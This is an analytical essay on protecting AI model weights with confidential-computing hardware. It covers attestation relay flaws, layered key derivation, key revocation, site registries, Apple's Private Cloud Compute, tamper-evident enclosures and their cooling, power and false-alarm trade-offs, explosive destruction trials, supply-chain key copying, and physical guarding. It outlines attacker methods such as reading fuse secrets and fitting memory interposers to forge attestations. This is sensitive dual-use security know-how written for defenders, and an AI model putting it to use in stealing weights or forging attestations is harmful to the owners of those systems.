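Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* objects to headlines that called confidential computing broken. Anjuna sells confidential-computing software, so it has an interest in the answer, but it is right that the researchers broke a way of using attestation, not the hardware that produces it. Engineers can change the protocol. One proposal is to attest after the handshake, when both sides have agreed on keys unique to that connection. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead presents TLSLatch, a system that verifies that the server's temporary key for the connection came from inside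 the TEE and holds back the customer's data until the check succeeds. TLSLatch requires no changes to the application.

Sakurai argues that in the better protocols, the relay attack works only if the attacker also obtains the server's private key or the attestation key. If Sakurai is right, a relay is mostly a way to exploit a key that somebody has already extracted. The new protocols would not stop an attacker who has the attestation key either, because the attacker could sign a false statement about where a temporary key came from.

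### Keys derived in layers

Designers can limit what an attacker gains from a flaw in firmware by deriving the attestation key in layers. The usual method is a standard called DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine, from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body. Let U be a unique secret in the chip's fuses, and let H(F₁) be the hash of the first piece of firmware that the chip loads. Before running the firmware, the hardware calculates

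K₁ = KDF(U, H(F₁)),

where KDF is a key derivation function, a one-way calculation that produces a new key. The hardware then blocks access to U until the next restart. The first piece of firmware uses K₁ to derive a key for the second piece in the same way,

K₂ = KDF(K₁, H(F₂)),

and erases K₁ before handing over control. Each layer can certify the public key of the next one, which gives a verifier a chain to follow from the manufacturer to the software now running.

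An attacker who finds a bug in F₂ and steals K₂ cannot work backwards to K₁ or U. When the manufacturer releases a fixed version, F₂′, it has a different hash, so the chip derives a new key that the attacker cannot calculate. If the bug was in F₁, replacing it changes K₁ and every key after it. In both cases the chip recovers without a visit from a technician.

None of this works if the attacker has read U from the fuses. The manufacturer's firmware is usually not secret, and its hash certainly isn't, so the attacker can calculate K₁ and K₂ for the current firmware and for every later version on the day it comes out.

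| What the attacker has stolen | What a firmware update renews | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| K₂, through a bug in F₂ | K₂ | Nothing, once verifiers reject the old version |
| K₁, through a bug in F₁ | K₁ and K₂ | Nothing, once verifiers reject the old version |
| Intel's certification key, through an interposer | The certification key | The new key, if the attacker can attach the interposer again |
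| U, read from the fuses | Nothing useful | Every key the chip derives for the rest of its life |

Even after a chip is updated, a thief can sign with its old key and claim to run the old firmware. To stop this, verifiers have to refuse that version from every chip, which cuts off honest owners who have not updated yet. Vendors therefore tend to allow a grace period, during which the thief can still use the old key.

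Caliptra is an open design for the part of a chip that performs these steps. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA developed it so that data-centre chips from different companies could prove their identity in the same way. It keeps the fuse secret encrypted under a key built into the chip's logic, much as Zonenberg and colleagues recommend for antifuses. Hardware passes the decrypted secret directly to the circuit that derives keys, so even Caliptra's firmware never has access to it.

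Caliptra also lets the chip's owner burn extra random bits into fuses after delivery and derive a second identity from U and those bits. Someone who copied U at the factory cannot calculate the second identity, so this helps against theft during manufacture and shipping. But the added bits are also in fuses, so a thief who opens the chip later can read them along with U. The IBM 4758 could recover more fully by replacing its key pair, but it needed a battery and an enclosure to protect a secret that was not in fuses.

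### Revoking a stolen key

When an update cannot help, verifiers have to stop accepting the chip. If somebody knows which key the thief has, revocation costs only one accelerator, which is worth tens of thousands of dollars and is a negligible part of a fleet of 100,000.

The theft of a key is hard to detect because the thief's signatures are valid and the key keeps working in the original chip, so neither the owner nor the verifier sees an error. Giving each chip a unique identity makes misuse easier to detect, but only if verifiers compare their records. They can conclude that someone has copied a key if one accelerator seems to be running in three countries, or to have done ten times as much work as its hardware allows. A thief who uses the key only once, to request one set of weights from one key service, may never produce such a contradiction.

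Revocation can also be slow, because a verifier has to report the compromise to the chip's manufacturer, which then has to investigate and publish an updated list. Sakurai recommends that the organisation running the machines keep its own list, so that it can withdraw a machine immediately.

Short-lived certificates limit how long a stolen key can be used. The verifier accepts a chip only if an authority has recently renewed its certificate, rather than until someone revokes it. If certificates last seven days, a key stolen at a random time can be used for three and a half days on average before its certificate expires. One-day certificates cut the average to twelve hours, but an outage at the authority then stops the whole fleet within a day.

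That calculation holds only if the thief cannot renew the certificate. If renewal requires a signature from a deeper key, someone who has stolen only a short-lived attestation key cannot renew, but someone who has read the fuse secret can derive the deeper key and renew indefinitely. Renewal therefore has to depend on something besides the chip's secrets. The authority could include a new random value in each certificate and require it at the next renewal. If a thief renewed first, the real chip would present an outdated value when it tried to renew, and the authority would know that the chip's secrets had been copied.

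This method protects an honest owner, whose chip keeps reporting. A cheating owner can stop the real chip from reporting and use its identity only on the copy. In that case, inspectors would do better to choose an identity from recent records and ask to see the accelerator it belongs to. An owner who ground the chip away to read its fuses would have nothing to show them. If the extraction left the chip intact, inspectors would have to look for signs of tampering instead.

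Revocation can only prevent later thefts of weights. If a thief with a forged report needs one minute to obtain the data key, cutting certificate lifetimes from a week to an hour makes little difference, because the thief finishes long before either certificate would expire. The shorter lifetime matters a lot to an owner who has to sign false records for months to hide a training run.

### Tying processors, accelerators and sites together

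A verifier could also defend against a borrowed GPU report by keeping a list of which GPUs are in which server and rejecting any other combination. The attacker would then need a report from a GPU listed in the same server as the processor whose key they stole. A server usually has eight GPUs, so one stolen processor key would work with only those eight.

Having the GPU verify the processor and sign the result would be better than relying on a list, which soon goes out of date because an operator can move parts between servers. But the GPU would have to identify the processor through a hardware connection that hostile software cannot imitate. If it signed whatever identity the software supplied, the attacker could supply a false one. And if the processor proved its identity with a key that an interposer can extract, the attacker could use that key to answer the GPU's challenges. A designer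 would need to keep that key out of main memory, as AMD does with its attestation key.

A verifier can also refuse machines that are not at a known site. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects moved toward this after TEE.fail showed that their rules were badly suited to the hardware. The projects let anyone join with a computer at home, while the manufacturers assumed that the computer was in a guarded data centre.

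Sakurai's scheme, TEE Anchor, is one of the simplest. The manufacturer's signed evidence includes the processor's chip identifier, and the organisation that owns the machine signs a certificate for that identifier. A verifier performs the normal attestation, then checks that the organisation has certified the identifier in the report. Someone who extracts a key from a processor bought on eBay can still forge reports, but the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to the eBay processor, which the organisation has not certified.

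In tests on a Google cloud server with TDX, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds. Earlier proposals that use a TPM, a separate security chip on the motherboard, need 300 to 550 milliseconds and add another component that attackers might target. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements work much like Sakurai's scheme but cover only Intel processors. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared registry of where machines are. Its members may visit a site to see the hardware in person, and a majority must approve each entry, so joining is slower, but users don't have to trust a single organisation.

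These schemes force the attacker to use a processor on the list. Without them, any processor of the right type would do, and the attacker could work at home. An attacker who gets a listed processor can still use its key on many fake machines, unless the verifier also limits how many connections each identifier may have.

An attacker could bypass a list by reading a machine's key before the organisation buys the machine. Sakurai leaves the security of the supply chain to the organisation and suggests resetting the machine's keys on arrival. Resetting them helps only if the new keys depend on something the earlier owner could not have read.

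A list of trusted sites is also only as trustworthy as the people guarding those sites. That is enough for a bank that lists its own servers. It gives little assurance to a model's owner who suspects the data centre, or to a state inspecting a rival, unless an independent party certifies the machines and keeps monitoring them.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple took a different approach to the same problem with Private Cloud Compute, a service introduced in 2024 that runs AI models when a request is too demanding for an iPhone or other Apple device. Apple assumed that a determined attacker might compromise some of its servers, and tried to make each one reveal little about any person the attacker chose to target.

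Some of its defences are physical. Apple photographs each server's components at high resolution during manufacture, then seals the case and activates a tamper switch. When the server reaches the data centre, several teams inspect it again while an outside observer watches. Apple issues a certificate for the server's keys, which derive from a secret in its security processor, only after this inspection. A customer's device won't send data to a server without such a certificate, so an attacker can't use a key from a stolen iPhone or an ordinary Mac to pose as one of these servers.

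The rest of the design limits what an attacker gets from a server that has passed all these checks:

- The device encrypts each request to a small set of servers, and only after confirming that they run software that Apple has published in a public log.
- An independent company relays the request and hides the device's network address, so Apple's systems do not know who sent it when they choose the servers.
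- A server deletes the request after answering it. It also generates new random keys for its disk at every restart and does not keep the old ones.

An attacker who wanted one politician's requests could not direct them to a compromised server, because nothing in the system identifies them as the politician's. The attacker would have to compromise a large part of the fleet, which is more expensive and more likely to be noticed.

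Some illustrative figures show how far this goes. Suppose there are 10,000 servers, an attacker controls one, and each request goes to a server at random. The attacker sees 0.01 per cent of all requests. For someone who makes ten requests a day, the chance that the attacker sees at least one of them during a year is

1 − 0.9999³⁶⁵⁰ ≈ 31 per cent.

So under this design, an attacker who compromises a server can read a random sample of requests. These have no names attached, although a request may itself contain a name. If the attacker also took over the system that distributes requests, they could send far more traffic to the compromised server, but still could not pick out one person's requests.

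Unlike most operators of AI chips, Apple designs the processors, the servers, the software and the customers' devices, so it can decide exactly which machines those devices will accept. It also asks customers to trust it as the manufacturer and to rely on the outside observer and the public log to keep it honest. A company that rents NVIDIA accelerators from a cloud provider would need three or four firms to cooperate to get the same result.

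The method is also much better suited to users' requests than to model weights. Apple can spread requests thinly because no server needs to see more than a few of them. But each server, or group of servers, that runs a model needs all of the model's weights. An attacker who gets the plaintext memory of one such server or group has the whole model, however many other servers there are.

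## Whether the envelope can be enforced in a working data centre

A server that runs a model needs the weights in a usable form, so the boundary around that server has to stay intact for as long as the weights are worth stealing. IBM has sold sealed cards that protect small computers in this way since the 1990s. An accelerator is much harder to seal because it runs hotter, breaks more often and costs far more to replace after a false alarm.

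### Getting the heat out

IBM says its 4769, a successor to the 4758, draws at most about 23 watts. NVIDIA's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and Petrie and Aarne discuss several ways to get that much heat out through a secure enclosure.

The tightest barrier would sit between the chip and its cold plate, the metal block that the coolant flows through. All the heat would then have to pass through the barrier itself, which causes a temperature difference of

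(power × thickness) / (conductivity × area).

Suppose the barrier is a tenth of a millimetre thick and covers 16 square centimetres, roughly the area of the B200's silicon. Plastic conducts about 0.2 watts per metre per degree, so the difference would be

(1,200 × 0.0001) / (0.2 × 0.0016) = 375 °C,

which would destroy the chip. Silicon conducts about 750 times better, and the difference would be only half a degree. A plastic film with sensing wires is therefore out of the question, but a thin silicon cover like the one on AMD's Versal TR chips might work if the bond between the layers also conducts well. The barrier would still have to protect the underside of the package, where the chip's electrical contacts are.

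A larger enclosure also contains the cold plate, with coolant lines running through the wall. Removing 1,200 watts from each chip takes about 1.7 litres of water a minute if the water warms by 10 °C. An attacker might be able to insert a thin tool through the pipes, so Petrie and Aarne suggest fitting them with a defensive layer that lets liquid through.

The enclosure could also contain a sealed coolant loop that passes heat to an outer loop through a heat exchanger in the wall, so that no pipe leads from outside to the chip. But the chip would run slightly warmer, and replacing a failed pump inside the enclosure would mean opening it.

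With any of these arrangements, an attacker who controlled the coolant supply could chill the chip without touching the enclosure. The device would therefore need to erase its secrets before it got too cold, as the 4758 did.

Air cooling is harder to secure because the enclosure needs large openings. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling them with metallised foam that blocks any straight path inside, and using radio waves to detect changes in the foam's shape. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) describes such a monitor, which compares the radio signal inside a computer with a stored reference and raises an alarm if the two differ too much. The monitor can cover a whole 19-inch server. An attacker might try to fake the expected signal, so *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) adds a programmable surface that randomly changes how the waves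 reflect.

For racks that already use liquid cooling, running the coolant lines through the wall seems the most practical choice. The owner can keep standard cold plates and leave the pumps outside, where technicians can reach them.

### How much to put in one enclosure

A barrier around a single chip is easy to maintain, because a technician can replace a failed chip and its barrier together. But it has to be part of the chip's design. Petrie and Aarne estimate that hardware changes of this kind would take 1 to 4 years to reach all the leading accelerators, and that the new chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development. A barrier around a tray or rack could be ready sooner because it does not have to fit closely around a particular chip.

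Large enclosures are a problem because accelerators often fail. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every 30 minutes, or 17,520 a year. Many of these do not require anyone to open a machine. According to *Leto* (2026), restarting the job on the same hardware resolved 22.7 per cent of failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, and a separate study of 256 GPUs found a figure of 73 per cent. At those rates, about 4,700 to 13,500 failures a year would remain, and a reset or a software fix would resolve some of them.

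Suppose, then, that 5 per cent of accelerators need physical repair each year. If they fail independently, the chance that an enclosure with n accelerators needs at least one repair in a year is

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

The table applies this to the NVL72, a liquid-cooled NVIDIA rack that holds 72 Blackwell GPUs in trays of four.

| Barrier around | GPUs inside | What crosses the barrier | Chance of a repair in a year | What one breach exposes |
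|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 1 | Heat, power and every data connection | 5 per cent | One chip's keys and its share of the model |
| Board | 2 | Coolant or heat, power, all links off the board | 10 per cent | Two chips and the processor beside them |
| Tray | 4 | Coolant, power, network and NVLink cables | 19 per cent | Four chips and the plain traffic between them |
| Rack | 72 | Coolant, power and network cables | 98 per cent | Probably a whole model |

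These figures count only the GPUs. Trays and racks also contain processors, network cards and other parts that fail, so the real chances would be higher.

A smaller enclosure also limits how much an attacker can steal, because a large model is spread over many GPUs and each holds only part of the weights. Someone who opens one chip's barrier gets that part, unless they can also use the chip's keys to request the rest.

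Petrie and Aarne propose putting more accelerators in the enclosure than the owner needs, much as solid-state drives carry spare memory, so that it never has to be opened for repairs. If 5 per cent failed each year, a rack of 72 GPUs would lose about 13 over four years, and its capacity would be about 10 per cent lower on average. As a rough guide, they think owners would accept 1 to 2 per cent in extra costs in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent to satisfy a regulation, and 20 per cent if senior leaders strongly supported the scheme. A sealed rack might therefore be acceptable under a treaty but not in an ordinary commercial data centre. Sealing would also work better for the NVL72, where every GPU connects through central switches, than for Google's grids of accelerators, where one dead device disrupts the routes between others.

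A tray looks like a reasonable compromise. An operator can pull out a sealed tray and plug in another without opening either, and a breach exposes four GPUs instead of 72. A designer could also put a chip-sized barrier inside the tray's barrier, so that an attacker would have to get delicate tools through the outer barrier to work on the inner one.

### Power for the sensors

Unless the design uses an enclosure PUF, the sensors need power from the moment the factory closes the enclosure, including during shipping, storage and every power cut. Thales' *Hardware Reference* gives a ten-year expected life for the battery that preserves the keys in one of the company's security modules. That is much longer than an accelerator stays useful for frontier development.

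The battery lasts that long only if the circuits draw very little current. A battery with a capacity of one ampere-hour can supply

1 / 87,600 hours ≈ 11 microamps

for ten years. A sensor system that drew 10 milliamps would empty it in about four days. Occasional checks of a wire mesh might need little enough current, but constant radio monitoring probably would not.

Batteries also create work and risk for honest owners. IBM specifies a minimum shipping temperature of −34 °C for the 4769, and an aircraft hold can get colder. For some of its older cards, IBM warns that removing a battery before connecting a fresh one could erase the protected data and leave the card useless.

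The best way to handle transport is probably to ship the device without valuable secrets and load them on arrival. An enclosure PUF, which needs no battery, would then show whether anyone had drilled through the enclosure on the way.

Once the secrets are on the device, the sensors need power even during an outage. Chypnosis defeated voltage alarms and an erasing circuit by lowering the supply voltage, so the enclosure needs an internal power source that can run the sensors and finish the erasure when the outside supply fails. If the battery also preserves the keys, as in IBM's cards, the owner needs to know when it is running low. IBM's 4769 card warns below 2.75 volts and treats its batteries as dead below 2 volts.

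### False alarms across a large fleet

Sensors that react to small disturbances will sometimes react to harmless ones. Garb and colleagues note that enclosures with continuously monitored meshes were more sensitive to their surroundings. Suppose a fleet has 100,000 accelerators, each worth $50,000 and housed in its own enclosure.

| False alarms per device per year | Alarms per year in the fleet | Average time between alarms | Yearly loss if each alarm destroys a chip |
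|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 per cent | 10 | Five weeks | $500,000 |
| 0.1 per cent | 100 | Three and a half days | $5 million |
| 1 per cent | 1,000 | Nine hours | $50 million |

At the middle rate, each accelerator would average one false alarm every thousand years, but the operator would have to deal with about two a week across the fleet. These interruptions would hardly matter in a fleet that already had 17,520 failures a year, and the hardware loss would be tolerable at 0.1 per cent of the fleet's value. At the highest rate, false alarms would destroy about 4 per cent of the fleet in four years, which would account for most of the extra cost that Petrie and Aarne think a regulated owner might accept.

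Letting each sensor trigger the response independently, as Petrie and Aarne recommend, makes false alarms more frequent. Ten independent sensors, each with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent a year, would give the device a rate of about 1 per cent. Requiring two sensors to agree would prevent most false alarms, but an attacker who disturbed only one sensor would go unnoticed.

Larger enclosures do not necessarily reduce the losses. If each enclosure holds a rack of 72 accelerators, the fleet has about 1,400 enclosures. With an annual false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per enclosure, the operator gets only one or two false alarms a year but loses 72 accelerators each time. The average loss is still about 100 accelerators a year.

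These averages also assume that the alarms are independent. A cooling failure could overheat thousands of accelerators within minutes and might trigger all their temperature sensors. IBM's approach of stopping the device first and erasing its keys only in more extreme conditions would help. For permanent destruction, the operator would want an even larger margin between a dangerous temperature and one that triggers the response.

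A saboteur might cause false alarms. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state could plant a hidden trigger in the security hardware and use it to disable a rival's accelerators. A mechanism that can destroy every chip in a data centre makes such a trigger much more valuable.

### Erasing keys or disabling the chip

Whether an alarm should permanently disable the accelerator depends on what the designer wants to prevent. Erasing the keys is enough to protect encrypted weights, but it doesn't prevent forbidden use. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to prevent such use by permanently disabling the accelerator.

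| Response | Effect | After a false alarm | Suitability for existing accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the keys | Encrypted data becomes unreadable | The owner may be able to load new keys after an inspection | Depends on where the device keeps its keys |
| Release stored electric charge | Excess voltage damages vulnerable circuits | The chip is lost | Good, since the main chip needs no redesign |
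| Set antifuses throughout the chip | The chip no longer has the settings it needs to run | The chip is lost | None, because the antifuses must be part of the design |
| Ignite a reactive material | Intense heat destroys critical components | The chip is lost, and there may be a fire risk | Experimental |

Disabling a chip does not necessarily protect its secrets. Excess voltage might ruin the arithmetic circuits but leave the root key readable in the chip's fuses. A designer who assumes that anything extractable outside the envelope is exposed would therefore erase the keys as well, and would do so before disabling the chip because erasure is quicker.

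Erasure alone seems the better choice for protecting weights if the owner can restore the device afterwards. After a false alarm, the owner would then have to inspect the accelerator but not replace it. IBM, however, rules out restoring the 4769, even when an accident triggers the sensor.

The BSides Las Vegas talk argues that physical destruction gives stronger guarantees than erasing keys. The speaker reported eight trials with explosives, using an older NVIDIA GPU, the P100, as the test device:

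- Four trials destroyed the chip, in some cases reducing it to powder.
- One dislodged the chip but did not clearly destroy it.
- Three left the chip intact or had no clear effect.

The speaker concludes that the method is reliable when properly set up, but each trial used a different arrangement, so there is no evidence that any of the successes is repeatable. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a method works at least 99 per cent of the time, a tester needs about 299 successes in a row, since

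0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05.

That would use up 299 GPUs, whereas an engineer can test an erasing circuit thousands of times on a few devices. The trials also covered only the destruction, and the speaker left connecting it to tamper sensors for future work.

The safety and legal problems are at least as serious. Operators would need trained staff, permits to store and handle the explosives, approval to ship the finished devices, a safe way to dispose of them, and containment that protected people even during a real break-in. The rules vary by jurisdiction. Licensed specialists carried out the trials, but the speaker hopes to develop a certified sealed unit that people can handle and transport without a licence. Even with such a unit, an annual false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent across 100,000 accelerators would mean an explosion every three or four days in buildings where technicians work. Commercial operators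 seem unlikely to accept that.

### Before the chip arrives

Someone could copy a device's key before the device has any working defences. Flashbots' *ZTEE*, an essay on chip supply chains by a blockchain research organisation, describes the common practice of key injection, in which someone generates a key outside the chip and then writes it to the chip. Whoever generates the key can keep a copy, and no later inspection of the chip would reveal this because keeping a copy doesn't change the chip.

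After manufacture, as many as ten parties may handle the chip during packaging, testing and other steps. If each had a 1 per cent chance of employing a thief who could copy the key, the chance that at least one did would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10 per cent.

Flashbots recommends that the chip generate its own key from electrical noise, preferably when the operator receives the chip or when someone verifies it. The parties who handled the chip earlier then have no key to copy. A physical unclonable function (PUF) could supply a further key that an attacker would also need. Somebody still has to confirm that the new public key came from a genuine chip and not an ordinary computer. Apple does this by inspecting each server on arrival, before issuing a certificate.

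By contrast, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the highest of RAND's five security levels, accepts a key that the manufacturer embeds in fuses as the accelerator's "unforgeable identity". This is hard to reconcile with its threat model, in which a state can spend up to $1 billion and has expertise years ahead of published research. Zonenberg and colleagues needed only a few thousand dollars of machine time to read antifuses.

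Under the draft, chip makers would protect accelerators against tampering during design, manufacture and integration. Buyers would test a sample of accelerators before accepting them and periodically inspect critical hardware, with techniques such as X-rays and electrical tests. Osborne (2026) reports in *AI's hidden attack surface* that counterfeits are getting into global distribution channels. Such checks may also catch these counterfeits, but they will not reveal a copied key.

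### The maintenance problem

The engineers who repair secure hardware have a legitimate reason to open it. Those who serviced early bank security modules had to open the case to change the battery, so they could disable the tamper sensors on one visit and take the keys on the next (Anderson, 2001, *The Correctness of Crypto Transaction Sets*).

Moving the batteries outside the sealed part solved the problem because they were the main component that needed maintenance. In a data centre, the accelerators themselves need maintenance, and they must stay inside the barrier.

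The closest equivalent is to replace the whole sealed tray and repair it somewhere else. Operators often depend on outside repairs already. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience, in which hardware failure rates were 2 to 5 per cent a month and many cases needed the vendor's help. *SIGMA* (2025), an account of a cluster with about 2,000 accelerators, reports that repair times depended mainly on when outside firms could service the accelerators. The average time to return a faulty machine to use fell from 56 hours to 5 over several months, on the optimistic assumption that a replacement was always available. A stock of sealed spares would therefore help reliability as well as security.

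The tray should erase its secrets before it leaves, but a broken device may be unable to do so. If the keys are in battery-backed memory, a technician can erase them by removing the batteries, as IBM instructs technicians to do when they replace one of its older cards. A root key in fuses stays in the broken chip, so the operator would have to revoke the chip's identity before sending it for repair. The repair workshop would then need to give the chip a new identity that did not depend on the old key, which current fuse designs may not allow.

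Some repairs will still have to take place inside the data centre. Thiergart and colleagues require at least two authorised people in the most sensitive areas at all times, and a cleared escort for any visiting vendor. This need not be expensive. If a fleet of 100,000 accelerators needs 5,000 repairs a year, and each occupies two escorts for two hours, the total is

5,000 × 2 × 2 = 20,000 hours,

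or about eleven full-time jobs. Escorts would make it much harder for one dishonest engineer to repeat the trick with the battery. They would not help if their employer had ordered the tampering.

### Resale and disposal

A retired accelerator may still be worth thousands of dollars, so the owner has a reason to sell it rather than destroy it. Before the sale, the owner can overwrite the flash memory and wait for the contents of the HBM to fade, but cannot remove the root key from the fuses. A buyer who reads that key may be able to forge attestations for as long as verifiers accept the key.

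Revoking the key at retirement prevents this, but it also stops an honest buyer from using the chip for confidential computing. The alternative is to let the new owner register the chip under a new identity, which must be derived from a new secret that the previous owner never had access to. If the chip cannot generate such a secret, destroying it is safer.

Inspectors also need to account for retired chips, because an owner could otherwise report an accelerator as scrapped and take it to a laboratory. Thiergart and colleagues cite NIST guidance that organisations should use anti-tamper technology at stages including disposal, although their own anti-tamper advice is mostly about manufacture.

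### Why guards are still needed

Petrie and Aarne think states can probably compromise the best existing enclosures, which protect small cryptographic devices. An enclosure for an accelerator would probably be weaker at first, because it would need coolant lines, more cables and some way to handle frequent repairs.

Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators with their own tamper protection, but they list as an open question whether suitable ones will be available in time. Their task force hopes to make this level of security possible by 2028 or 2029. Meanwhile, the building would have to provide much of the protection, with shielded walls, interlocking doors, motion sensors and guards who respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the protected material is stored.

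Even the shorter time is too long to protect a bare server, since someone can fit a memory interposer in about three minutes. If an enclosure delays the attacker for half an hour, the same guards arrive in time. An enclosure that forces the attacker to use a laboratory helps even more, because the guards then only have to notice a missing tray or someone carrying one out.

Thiergart and colleagues also limit how fast data can leave the area that holds the weights. Suppose the limit is one million bytes per second. An attacker who had got a one-terabyte model out of the hardware would need

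10¹² / 10⁶ = 1 million seconds ≈ 12 days

to send it over the network. They could carry it out on a disk much faster, so the limit works only if the guards also control what people take through the doors.

If the data centre's owner is under suspicion, another party has to help guard it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that both sides jointly monitor the perimeter and the entrances through which chips pass. Inspectors would probably install their own cameras facing the chips, to check that nobody removes, adds or modifies any. The paper rates joint monitoring of the perimeter and entrances as highly feasible within two years, since data centres already have fences and cameras. It cites the START nuclear arms treaty as a precedent.

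Cankaya expects physical guarding to remain necessary for the foreseeable future, because a defender who does not know everything a state's laboratories can do cannot be sure that an enclosure will withstand them. Cankaya doubts that anyone will solve this problem soon, "if ever". Any guards would come from diverse backgrounds, and inspectors would work in mixed teams and watch one another, because a rival state might try to recruit them.
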